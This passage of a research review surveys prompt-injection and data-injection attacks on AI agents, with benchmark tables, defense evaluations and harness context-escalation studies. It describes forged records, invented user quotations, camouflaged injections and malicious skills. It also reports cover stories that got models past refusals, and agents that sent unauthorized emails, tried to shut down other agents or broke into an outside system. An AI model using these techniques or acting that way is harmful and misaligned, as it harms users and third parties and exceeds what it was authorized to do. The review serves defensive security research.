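A working demonstration doesn't show how often an attack succeeds, so Choi and colleagues also tested six models outside any agent. They gave each model a tool result and a simple question about it, such as who had sent an email, how many events a calendar held or which identifier belonged to a button. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the attacker's data. The benchmark has 112 cases in JSON, mostly based on real data from services such as GitHub and Google Workspace, and 45 synthetic cases in the list format that Nanobrowser uses for web pages.

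| Model | Attack success on JSON | Attack success on web page data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The JSON rates range from 31.3 to 43.3%, and the web rates from 33.3 to 100%. The web rates are probably high partly because web agents don't escape delimiters in page text, so an attacker can copy the real ones exactly. When Choi and colleagues replaced the exact copies with inexact ones, GPT-5.2's rate on web data fell from 100% to between 20.0 and 53.3%. The choice of character made little difference on JSON, where escaping already ruled out an exact copy.

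Without an attack, these models could read the data well enough, answering 81.2 to 84.8% of the ordinary JSON questions and 97.8 to 100% of the web questions correctly. The web results also suggest that susceptibility depends a good deal on the model, since every attack worked on the two GPT models while a third of them worked on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

All six date from the second half of 2025, and the evidence on later models is mixed. The click attack worked on Opus 4.8, but there is no published success rate, so the result shows only that the weakness remained. *SudoBench* (2026) tested ten models, most of them newer, on a different kind of forgery. The harness correctly labeled each document's source as unauthenticated, but the document contained a false label naming a trusted colleague. The models followed the false label in 8 of 150 runs. In another 150 runs, the document falsely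 stated that the session had the permission needed for an action, and the models acted on that statement 17 times.

Six of the ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, never followed either forgery, while DeepSeek V3.2 accepted the false permission in 9 of 15 runs. With only 15 runs of each kind per model, a score of zero is consistent with a true rate as high as 18.1%. The rates are also not comparable with those of Choi and colleagues, because *SudoBench* gave its models an explicit statement about trust that they could weigh against the forgery. The low rates may be due as much to that statement as to the models.

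### Defenses built for a different attack

To test existing defenses, Choi and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, the benchmark of agent tasks with injected commands. They used 96 of its tasks, involving email, Slack, banking and travel, and added 108 data injection attacks to its 935 instruction injections. The agent ran on GPT-5.2, which its developer had already trained to resist injected commands. Data injection succeeded much more often than instruction injection, which succeeded at most 0.7% of the time under any defense.

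| Defense | Approach | Data injection success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected commands | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model checks actions against the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Randomized field names | Adds a random string to each field's name | 28.7% |
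| CaMeL, no policy | Keeps outside text from the model that picks actions | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where values came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls to those a policy allows | 22.2% |
| CaMeL Strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

The filters at the top of the table check for features that a data injection lacks. Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 injected commands and none of the 108 forged records. AlignmentCheck compares the agent's actions with the user's request, but the user did ask the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. AlignmentCheck approved the agent's behavior in 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a human. In 13 of those 14 cases it gave an unrelated reason, so the reviewer would have looked for the wrong problem.

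Progent did better because its policies can restrict the values in a tool call, for example by listing the accounts an agent may pay. It stopped the attacks that forged a restricted value but not the others. Utility was 81.4% with Progent and 86.5% with no defense.

In CaMeL's weakest setting, a separate model with no access to tools reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the agent needs. Forged records misled that model too, and it passed the wrong values along. The normal setting should have caught many of these because it tracks where each value came from, but Choi and colleagues found a bug that dropped the tracking information during extraction. They reported it to CaMeL's developers. The 23.1% therefore describes the software as it stood and is weak evidence of how well the design could work.

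CaMeL Strict stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent completed only 35 of the 96 tasks (36.5%), compared with 83 without a defense. A strict rule about data flow could cause this drop by blocking legitimate tasks. For example, the account number on a genuine invoice also comes from text that an outsider wrote, so a rule that kept all such text away from payments would block genuine invoices as well as fraudulent ones. Choi and colleagues conclude that tracking data can prevent the attack entirely, but that it is much harder outside a benchmark to write policies precise enough to keep the agent useful.

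### What random identifiers can and cannot do

Randomizing field names applies the idea behind Atlas to data in general. The harness adds a fresh random string to each field name and tells the model to trust only fields that carry it. An attacker who forges an email in advance doesn't know the string. The method kept utility at 83.3% and cut the attack success rate to 28.7%, which is close to Progent's result, and it needs no written policy.

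The attacks that still worked added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, if the user asks for the total of all recent transactions, the agent may include a forged one even though its fields have the wrong names, because the task doesn't require the agent to look up a particular field.

On the simpler question-answering test, random strings reduced the success rate of JSON attacks to between 0 and 3.0%. The rate stayed in that range even when Choi and colleagues gave the attacker the correct string, so secrecy can't explain the result. Perhaps the added instruction made the models more attentive to the structure of the data, although the experiment did not separate the two effects. On web pages, the defense worked only when the attacker didn't have the right identifier. The success rate was zero when the attacker guessed wrong or did not try to guess, and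 60.0 to 100% when the attacker had the right identifier. The method also needs data with named fields or numbered elements, so it can't protect free-form text.

Deleting anything that resembles a delimiter from untrusted fields worked about as well on JSON, where attacks succeeded 0 to 3.0% of the time, but attacks on web data still succeeded up to 26.7% of the time. The deletion also damaged web addresses, file paths and other legitimate content. Correct answers to ordinary JSON questions dropped from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%, and the web scores dropped further.

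### Checking whether a source could know

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) proposes a defense against a closely related attack, in which the attacker leaves the boundaries between records intact but puts a claim in a field where it doesn't belong. For example, a user asks an agent to order from the highest-rated restaurant. The platform rates one restaurant 4.5 and the attacker's restaurant 3.9, but restaurants write their own descriptive tags, and the attacker's tag claims a platform rating of 4.9. If the agent believes the tag, it orders from the wrong restaurant, and a guardrail that checks the order against the user's request won't catch the error. Kariyappa and colleagues call this provenance overreach. A restaurant's tags have no authority to establish its platform rating, whether or not the number is correct.

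PIPES examines each tool result before the agent reads it. It checks whether the content of each part is the kind of information that belongs there, which the researchers call the part's prior. For example, tags should describe food. It also checks whether the content contradicts a more trusted source, such as the platform's own rating. PIPES does not reject a part just because it comes from an untrusted source, so the agent can still read reviews and emails.

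For data with fixed fields, someone writes down in advance who controls each field and what it should contain. Open-ended content needs a different method, since an email can legitimately be about almost anything. Ordinary code first divides the result into units that each come from a single source, such as one email with its authenticated sender. A language model then checks whether each unit fits what the agent was doing. If the agent opened the inbox to find a verification code from GitHub, the email should contain a code and come from GitHub. A deployment can block, label or remove whatever fails. In the experiments, PIPES removed the whole unit.

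Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defense and adjusts to it. The attacker was a language model that controlled one field or passage. It had up to ten attempts at each of 195 cases, and after each failure it could see the agent's reasoning and the defense's verdict. An attack counted as successful if any attempt worked, which is a harder test for a defense than the single attempt most benchmarks allow.

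| Agent's model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, PIPES | Utility, no defense | Utility, PIPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.7% | 2.3% | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.6% | 1.1% | 84.0% | 86.5% |

The figures are averages over six sets of tasks, including food delivery, travel booking and work on GitHub. The small gains in utility are probably noise, since three of the sets have only 20 tasks each, so one task moves a set's score by five points. For comparison, a guardrail that reviewed the Gemma agent's proposed actions let through 29 to 50% of attacks on the delivery, in-store and travel tasks. Like AlignmentCheck, it failed because the actions made sense given what the agent believed.

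Most of the attacks that PIPES flagged failed its check on priors. In data with fixed fields, it flagged attacks almost entirely because the content did not belong in its field. Attacks in emails and web pages more often failed both checks, and very few failed only the comparison with a trusted source.

Kariyappa and colleagues did not test PIPES on the forged records of Choi and colleagues. Dividing the data with ordinary code ought to help. The code would keep the thief's fake second email inside the real one, under the thief's address, and PIPES would then remove or keep the whole message. But the checker is itself a language model, so the record that fools the agent could fool it too. Someone also has to supply an accurate description of each field. The researchers wrote theirs from documentation and sample data, and they would like tool developers to publish such descriptions as standard.

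PIPES does not check whether a claim is true. An invoice from the supplier's hacked mailbox would probably pass, because it comes from the expected sender and contains the expected kind of information. PIPES might catch it if the invoice's account number could be compared with the supplier's old one from a more trusted source, such as the company's own payment records, but an honest supplier that had changed banks would fail the same check.

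## False circumstances that make a harmful action look appropriate

Suppose the email assistant finds a message from a finance company it has no record of. The message says that the supplier sold the company its unpaid invoices last month, as businesses short of cash often do, and gives the account where the company now collects them. If that is true, the money is owed to the finance company, and paying the supplier would be a mistake. If it is false, the sender is trying to steal the payment. In both cases, the sender uses its own name and address, the mail server records them correctly, and no part of the message imitates the manager or a tool. The message doesn't need to contain a command either, because the manager has already asked the assistant to pay the invoice.

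Perfect tracking of who wrote every word would show only that a stranger had made this claim, and the model would still have to decide whether to act on it. The DeepMind category of semantic manipulation covers messages that rely on slant or an authoritative tone, but this one could be neutral in tone.

### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that researchers miss attacks based on false circumstances when they treat prompt injection as instructions hidden in data. They give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. Whether the refund is appropriate depends on whether the approval is real. A defense that kept the email from influencing the assistant at all would block real approvals as well as false ones.

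Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their alternative on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum put forward in 2004. On this theory, whether someone may pass on a piece of information depends on the norms of the setting as well as the content. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Each norm has five parameters, which the two researchers extend from disclosing information to taking any action.

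- The sender is whoever originated the request.
- The recipient is whoever receives the result, such as the person who gets an email or a payment.
- The subject is the person or organization whose data or interests are at stake.
- The type of information covers both the data and, in the extended version, the kind of action requested.
- The transmission principle is the condition that makes the action acceptable, such as the user's consent.

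If the finance company is lying, its message is accurate about who is writing, who would get the money and what kind of action the company wants, but it misrepresents the transmission principle, because the company has no right to collect the debt. An agent that gets all five parameters right must still judge whether the action is legitimate, for example whether it serves the user's interests. Attackers can manipulate that judgment too, perhaps by describing the harm a delay would cause.

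The framework also covers older attacks. A forged system label misrepresents who sent a message, and a command to ignore earlier instructions implies authority the attacker lacks. This is partly a new description of known failures, and the framework would not have predicted how heavily models rely on style relative to role labels. It is more useful for designing tests, since a researcher can make one parameter false at a time.

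### One clause in 4,200 emails

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of work emails. The two emails in each pair differed only in one clause. In one version, the clause was a claim that the assistant already had permission to act, for instance under a company policy. In the other, it was neutral, often a remark that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contained stock prompt-injection phrases.

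The researchers ran these emails through Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, Meta's classifiers for detecting injections, to see whether the scores separated the two versions. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.59, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The test made that result likely. Meta built the classifiers to find injection patterns, and these emails had none. The classifiers also didn't receive the user's request, so they had no information about what the user had authorized. A classifier trained to flag every claim of prior permission would also flag the true ones. The experiment is good evidence against relying on a filter that reads only the incoming email. A filter that also read the user's request might do better.

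The next test gave the emails to an assistant that could send replies. Its system prompt allowed it to act when appropriate. The user asked it either to reply to the emails or to summarize them, and it should never have replied when asked for a summary. The researchers compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version of the same model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection.

| Model | Summary requested, neutral clause | Summary requested, false permission | Reply requested, neutral clause | Reply requested, false permission |
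|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The percentages show how often the assistant sent a reply. When the user had asked for a summary, the false claim of permission added only three or four points. Llama sent unauthorized replies about half the time even without the claim. So the main fault in this test was a poor sense of what the user had delegated, and SecAlign's training seems to have made it worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training targeted the form of injections, or assumed a simpler setting in which outside text never justifies an action.

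SecAlign also did worse at reporting attacks. Neither model sent an email in response to any of the 4,300 injections that people wrote for a public contest. But when the user asked for warnings about suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%.

### Attacks that adapt to the agent

The fixed emails worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, in only 0.67% of cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second copy of the model write the attacks and revise them after each failure, using feedback from a judge. The attacker got three series of up to 15 attempts at each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, and its first email worked 61.4% of the time. The best emails also worked on models they had not been written for. Of these emails, 92.6% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

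Most of this evidence involves more than false circumstances. The most common successful strategy was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. Sonnet 4.6 had recognized the original claim of permission as the sender's own, but it accepted the invented quotation as the user's word. The quotation is a forged source, much like the forged maintainer comment that fooled coding agents. The assistant was also instructed to send appropriate replies without asking the user first, which removed an obvious way to check.

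Another version of the experiment was closer to the finance company's message. The researchers told the attacker to argue only from values, such as the harm of leaving a client waiting, and not to invent quotations or prior agreements. These attacks rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded in 79.0% of scenarios on GPT-5.2, but the attacker often broke the rules by claiming that the user had agreed to something, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat this result as qualitative.

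In one case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an outsider gave an agent false norms by adding invented "holidays" to its constitution, a document of rules that it consulted. Each holiday had its own customs, and one allowed the agent to send professional emails without permission. Following these customs, the agent tried to shut down other agents, removed people from a Discord server and sent unauthorized emails. The researchers think explicit rules calling for the same behavior would have aroused more suspicion, though a single case can't establish that.

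False statements may also sway an agent that reviews another agent's requests. In the deception experiments of *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), the reviewing agent approved requests in 40 to 44% of transcripts that contained a false claim and 27% of those that did not. The difference was large in one environment (48% against 16%) and small in another (48% against 44%). But the requesting agent decided whether to lie, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 69% of its transcripts, so other differences between honest and dishonest transcripts may explain some of the gap. The researchers counted a claim as false only if the evidence contradicted it, which leaves out claims that nobody could check, like the finance company's.

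### Misjudging what the user delegated

Agents can also get their circumstances wrong when nobody is trying to deceive them. In 300 scenarios involving email, code, project management and finance, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a user delegate a type of task without listing what the delegation excluded. A colleague then made a request outside its scope. Some runs included one to ten earlier requests within scope, while others had no history.

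The models carried out fewer out-of-scope requests when they had a history of earlier interactions. The rate fell from 29.9% to 7.0% for Sonnet 4.6, from 32.2% to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4. The models still carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests, so they had not simply become more reluctant to act. An attacker who could shape the earlier interactions might use the same effect to make a later request seem normal.

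In another 100 scenarios, a colleague forwarded an outside contact's email and asked for both an authorized internal task, such as updating a tracker, and a message to the contact, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Stating the boundary explicitly evidently helps, but none of these emails falsely claimed that the user had already given approval.

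### How far "always" follows

The assistant's existing rule, to pay only suppliers in the address book, would block the finance company's request if it came from a thief, but also if the company had really bought the debt. If the office manager loosened the rule to allow payment to whoever now owns the debt, the assistant could pay the real buyer, but a thief with a good story could also get paid. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generalize this into an impossibility argument that an attacker can always describe circumstances that would make an action appropriate if they were real, and a defender who rejects all such descriptions will also reject true ones.

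Their proof uses the point that a model must treat identical contexts identically. Let w⁺ be a state of the world in which an action is appropriate, and w⁻ one in which an attacker has made the action look appropriate when it isn't. Suppose the agent observes exactly the same thing, o, in both states, including the results of any checks it has run. Let p be the probability that it acts after observing o. Then

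P(acts in w⁻) + P(does not act in w⁺) = p + (1 − p) = 1

The first term is the chance of carrying out the attack, and the second is the chance of blocking a legitimate action. Because they sum to 1, at least one of them is 50% or more. An agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation will either always carry out the attack or always block the legitimate action.

The proof is correct, but it depends on the two states being indistinguishable. If the assistant can phone the supplier on a number the company already had, and the supplier answers truthfully, the observations differ and the theorem no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this. They prove that the bound holds wherever such a pair of states exists, not that one exists in every deployment. They also predict that these situations will become common as agents grow more autonomous.

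If the prediction is right and every available set of checks leaves some ambiguous pair, the theorem guarantees a dilemma for at least one action, but that action may be unimportant. A developer could require confirmation for every new payee and leave the ambiguity in low-stakes actions, such as acknowledging receipt of a document. The theorem also applies to a human clerk with the same information, so the weakness it describes is not specific to language models.

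The two errors needn't be equally costly, either. Let q be the share of messages like the finance company's that are fraudulent, L the loss from paying a thief and C the cost of delaying a genuine payment. Paying at once costs qL on average, and waiting costs (1 − q)C. Waiting is cheaper whenever

q / (1 − q) > C / L

If the invoice is for $20,000 and a day's delay costs $50, the assistant should wait and check when more than about one such message in 400 is fraudulent. The argument therefore supports a weaker claim than the title suggests. An agent can't avoid both errors when it must decide alone on claims it can't check, but its developer can often choose which error it makes and give it ways to check.

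### When a bad observation is worse than none

An agent that can't verify a claim might do better to ignore it and rely on what it already knows. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested this with an agent that answered questions by searching a collection of Wikipedia pages. They changed only what the searches returned and kept the agent's prompt, tools and eight-step limit the same. The searches returned real results in the clean condition, misleading results in the corrupted condition, and no evidence in the no-feedback condition, where the agent had to answer from what the model had learned in training.

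The main corrupted condition, called Shuffled, replaced the text the agent asked for with unrelated paragraphs. The table also includes FEVER, a fact-checking task, and a small test on arithmetic problems in which a calculator returned wrong numbers. Scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several pages, measure how much the answer's wording overlaps with that of the correct answer, up to 100. The other scores are percentages correct.

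| Task and model | Clean | No feedback | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Every agent did better with no evidence than with corrupted evidence. Some of the Shuffled scores are so low that false beliefs may not fully explain them. An agent that guessed on FEVER, which has only a few possible verdicts, would do much better than 3.1%. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps on the shuffled HotpotQA questions, which suggests it often kept searching for something it could use.

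Zhang and colleagues also tested two conditions closer to a plausible lie, using Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. When every search returned pages on related topics that didn't contain the answer, the agent scored 9.5, still well below the 22.3 it scored with no evidence. When only the first search was misleading, it scored 39.1, not far below its clean score. Misleading observations throughout the task were therefore worse than none, but the agent recovered much of the loss when good evidence arrived later. An attacker who controls one email among many is in a weaker position than one who controls everything the agent can consult.

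Warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable helped only a little. The agent also hedged more in runs that later failed, so it could express doubt about misleading evidence and still follow it. Zhang and colleagues then tried a check that repeated each search and rejected inconsistent results. With Qwen, at high levels of corruption, the check rejected nearly all the bad evidence, but the agent's answers improved only modestly. With Llama, the check made the answers worse. Without the rejected results, the agent had to rely on its model's own knowledge, and these small models often lacked the answer.

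The models are old by late-2026 standards, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The limit on filtering applies more broadly, because a model can't work out from its training who owns a supplier's unpaid invoices. If it rejects the finance company's message, it must either use another source of information or leave the decision to the manager.

### Attacks in the language of the document

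Zhang and colleagues used misleading text that was not written to deceive an agent. An attacker can instead write a false conclusion in the style of the surrounding document. For example, a sentence planted in an earnings report might read like an analyst's comment and recommend selling the stock. In *Blind Spots in the Guard*, Pai (2026) calls this domain-camouflaged injection and compares it with attacks that openly tell the agent to ignore its instructions.

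Pai set 45 tasks on financial, legal and general documents, and had a language model read each document and write a camouflaged attack to match it. A detector built on Llama 3.1 8B, given a few examples of open attacks, caught 93.8% of the open attacks but only 9.7% of the camouflaged ones. A detector built on Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 100% and 55.6%. The Llama detector reported high confidence in 96.7% of its misses, so a developer could not have caught those by sending uncertain cases to a person. Adding three camouflaged examples to the prompt raised Gemini's detection rate for camouflaged attacks to 90.4%, but Llama's only to 19.4%.

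An injection that evades a detector may still fail to persuade the agent. In a June 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, Pai measured how often agents adopted the attacker's conclusion over 3,510 trials. One defense, called spotlighting, put markers around the document to label it as untrusted. Another had Claude Haiku rewrite the document in neutral language before the agent read it.

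| Agent's model | Open attack, no defense | Camouflaged, no defense | Camouflaged, spotlighting | Camouflaged, paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 14.4% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1% | 22.2% | 23.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.9% | 21.1% | 20.0% | 3.3% |

Camouflage made attacks more successful on Haiku, about equally successful on Llama and less successful on Gemini. The financial tasks were the most vulnerable on every model, with attacks succeeding 26.7 to 33.3% of the time when there was no defense. Analysts routinely write in the tone of a recommendation, so the attacker's sentence looks like the rest of a financial document.

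Paraphrasing was the most consistent defense, and the agents completed more of their real tasks with it. Pai attributes this to the removal of authoritative, directive phrasing. If so, paraphrasing would do little against the finance company's message, because an accurate paraphrase would keep the account number and the false statement that the supplier had sold its invoices. The attackers also didn't adapt their text to survive paraphrasing. Pai used synthetic documents and a language model as the judge, and based most of the figures on 90 trials, so small differences between defenses mean little.

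### When the user tells the false story

The person instructing the agent can also lie about the circumstances. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main escalations.

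Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators claimed to be employees of legitimate security firms and told Claude it was taking part in defensive testing. Companies do hire outsiders to try to break into their systems, and the technical steps can be the same as in a real attack. The owner's consent makes such testing legitimate, and the operators lied about having it. Their software also hid the wider purpose from Claude by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own.

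The false story came from the direct user, so this was not indirect prompt injection. Separating the user's instructions from outside text would not have stopped it, and the case doesn't show how often outsiders' text misleads agents. It does show that a false story worked on a deployed agent for long enough to do damage. A long record of activity can reveal a purpose that isn't visible in any single task, and Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection.

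Other companies and security researchers have reported direct users telling similar false stories. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker linked to China who asked Google's Gemini for help with a compromised system. Gemini refused on safety grounds, but gave useful answers after the attacker claimed to be in a hacking competition. Google noted that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant. Claims Journal (2026) reports that an attacker who broke into Mexican government systems told Claude the work was for a bug bounty, a reward organizations offer for finding flaws in their systems. According to Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, Claude resisted at first because instructions to delete logs and stay hidden were suspicious, but the attacker eventually got its help.

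Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the operating model of the 2025 campaign, using AI to run attacks with little human involvement, has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. The report does not establish that the campaign's cover story spread too. In one of its cases, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to score a radio station's staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator relabeled it in neutral terms and kept the scoring.

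Circumstances can mislead an agent even when nobody has lied about them. OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), which draws on reporting by SecurityWeek, describes a cybersecurity evaluation of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. A configuration error had left the test environment connected to the open internet. The model broke into an outside party's system, gained administrator access and read personal information, all while treating its actions as authorized parts of the test.

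## How the surrounding software loses track of sources and rules

The harness determines what an agent's model reads before each step and which role label each part carries. Suppose it correctly labels a stranger's email as a tool result, but later copies a sentence from that email into the system prompt, or keeps a summary of the session that attributes the sentence to the office manager. Even a model that followed role labels perfectly would then go wrong, because the sentence is now attributed to the wrong source. A harness can also drop a real rule, such as the manager's limit on payments, leaving the model no sign that the rule existed.

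### What a harness puts in the context

In the invoice example, the context held a system prompt, a request and some tool results. Many products also load files of standing instructions that a user or project keeps on disk. They add descriptions of installed skills (packages that enable an agent to do a particular job), configuration settings and facts about the computer, such as a list of the files in the current folder.

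Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, examined how 12 products assemble all this, among them Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work across a user's whole computer. They represent each source of text as

S = (s, ρ, σ)

where s is the text, ρ is the role the harness gives it and σ is its scope. The scope can be a single session, one project or everything the user does with the agent. OpenAI ranks five roles, from system at the top through developer, user and assistant to tool at the bottom.

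Products differ in which role they assign to the same source. A project's file of standing instructions enters the user role in Codex and Claude Code, but the system role in OpenClaw, Cline, OpenCode and several others. Some choices give strangers' text a surprisingly high role. The version of Claude Code that Li and colleagues tested put a project's recent commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to their changes, in the system role. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, so a maintainer who asked the agent to review a stranger's change could load the stranger's note as system text before deciding whether to accept the change.

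To find such cases, the researchers built a tool in which a language model read each harness's source code and listed the possible sources. The tool then placed a random string in each source and looked for it in the harness's request to the model. This confirmed 282 sources, between 15 and 41 per product. The harnesses put 183 of them (65%) in the system role, 60 in the user role, 9 in the assistant role and 30 in the tool role. Defenses that assume outside text arrives in tool results would therefore miss most of the ways text can get into these products.

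### Text that moves to a more trusted position

Many of the 282 sources are files on the user's computer. A stranger can't normally edit these files, but the agent can, and a stranger can try to persuade it to. If a web page got a coding agent to add a sentence to a project's standing instructions, the harness would load that sentence in later sessions with a higher role and no sign that it came from the web.

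Li and colleagues use the term "context privilege escalation" for text moving from one source to another with a higher role (ρ₁ < ρ₂), a wider scope (σ₁ < σ₂), or both. They counted 1,761 pairs of sources between which such a move was conceivable. Of these, 940 would raise only the role, 640 would widen only the scope, and 181 would do both.

They tested every pair with a harmless instruction, such as adding a tag to the reply. They put the instruction in the lower source, ran the agent, deleted the original, and then started the agent again on an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the instruction reached the higher position on 1,315 paths, and the agent followed it on 1,034.

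| Product | Confirmed sources | Of these, in the system role | Paths tested | Instruction reached the higher position | Agent followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 41 | 33 | 468 | 48% | 47% |
| OpenCode | 25 | 9 | 246 | 80% | 60% |
| Goose | 29 | 23 | 244 | 97% | 71% |
| Hermes Agent | 24 | 15 | 171 | 87% | 53% |
| Codex | 20 | 12 | 127 | 72% | 63% |
| Cline | 22 | 9 | 103 | 91% | 78% |
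| Gemini CLI | 27 | 17 | 102 | 100% | 64% |
| Kimi CLI | 17 | 11 | 74 | 53% | 46% |
| Aider | 16 | 9 | 62 | 68% | 39% |
| Pi-mono | 26 | 21 | 58 | 67% | 66% |
| Qwen Code | 20 | 13 | 55 | 100% | 76% |
| Claude Code | 15 | 11 | 51 | 88% | 75% |

These percentages assume that the attacker already controls the lower source, so they are not the chance that a malicious web page takes over the product. Such control is easy to get with a web page and much harder with a settings file. The test instruction was also harmless, so the model had little reason to refuse it. However, Li and colleagues used one simple template throughout, and an attacker who tailored the text might succeed on more paths. The choice of model also made some difference, with Claude Code following the instruction on 61% of paths with Claude Opus 4.6 and 75% with GPT-5.5.

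The researchers reported their findings to the developers of all 12 products, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released versions meant to reduce the problem. Li and colleagues also want every vendor to publish a context manifest, a list of everything the harness may load, with each item's role and scope. Users can't protect a source they don't know about, and most vendors don't clearly document which sources their products load.

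### Guidance that loads before the first request

An attacker doesn't have to persuade the agent if the user installs the attacker's text. OpenClaw users extend the agent with skills from a public marketplace, and a skill can add guidance files to the context when the agent starts. OpenClaw treats these files as trusted advice on how to work. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan's Whisper*, found 134 popular skills that hook into the agent's operation in this general way, and the highest-rated had 221,000 downloads.

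Liu and colleagues wrote 26 malicious skills whose guidance mostly avoided direct orders and described harmful actions as good practice. One skill described a project's version history as clutter, and when the user later asked the agent to free disk space, the agent deleted the history. This is a false circumstance like those in the previous section, but here the harness presents it as part of the agent's own working principles.

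The researchers tested each skill on six models with two ordinary requests, for a total of 312 runs. The attacks succeeded from 16.0% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most resistant model, to 64.2% on DeepSeek-V3.2, the most vulnerable. These rates count very different outcomes as successes. Ten of the skills had to make the agent carry out a harmful action, eight had to make it give unsafe advice, and eight only had to add something like an advertisement to its reply. Some of the harmful results might have occurred without the attacks. The only baseline without malicious guidance used an older model, DeepSeek-V3, which sometimes produced the unwanted result in three of six categories.

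Scanning the skills beforehand did little good, since none of three detection methods flagged more than one of the 26. A commercial vetting service gave the ten most dangerous skills an average risk score of 19.75 out of 100, but gave a popular legitimate skill that modifies the system a score of 100. The scanners seem to look for dangerous code, while these files contain mostly plain advice. Still, the attacker needs the user to install a skill, which is harder than getting an agent to read a page.

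### Compaction, step by step

All of this text accumulates during a session, and eventually the harness has to shorten it. Compaction usually goes as follows.

1. The harness compares the number of tokens in the context with a threshold, often 90 to 95% of the window.
2. Once the context passes the threshold, the harness sends the history to a model, usually the same one that runs the agent, and asks for a summary.
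3. It builds a new context from the system prompt and the summary. Some products also keep the most recent messages word for word.
4. The agent continues from there. At the next compaction, the model summarizes the old summary together with whatever has happened since.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, write this as a rule for updating the context. Let z be the current context, a the agent's next action, o the resulting observation, B the token limit and C the compaction step. The next context is

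z′ = z ⊕ (a, o) if that fits within B, and z′ = C(z ⊕ (a, o)) if it does not

where ⊕ means joining the texts. Because z′ replaces z, a mistake in one summary passes into every later one unless something corrects it.

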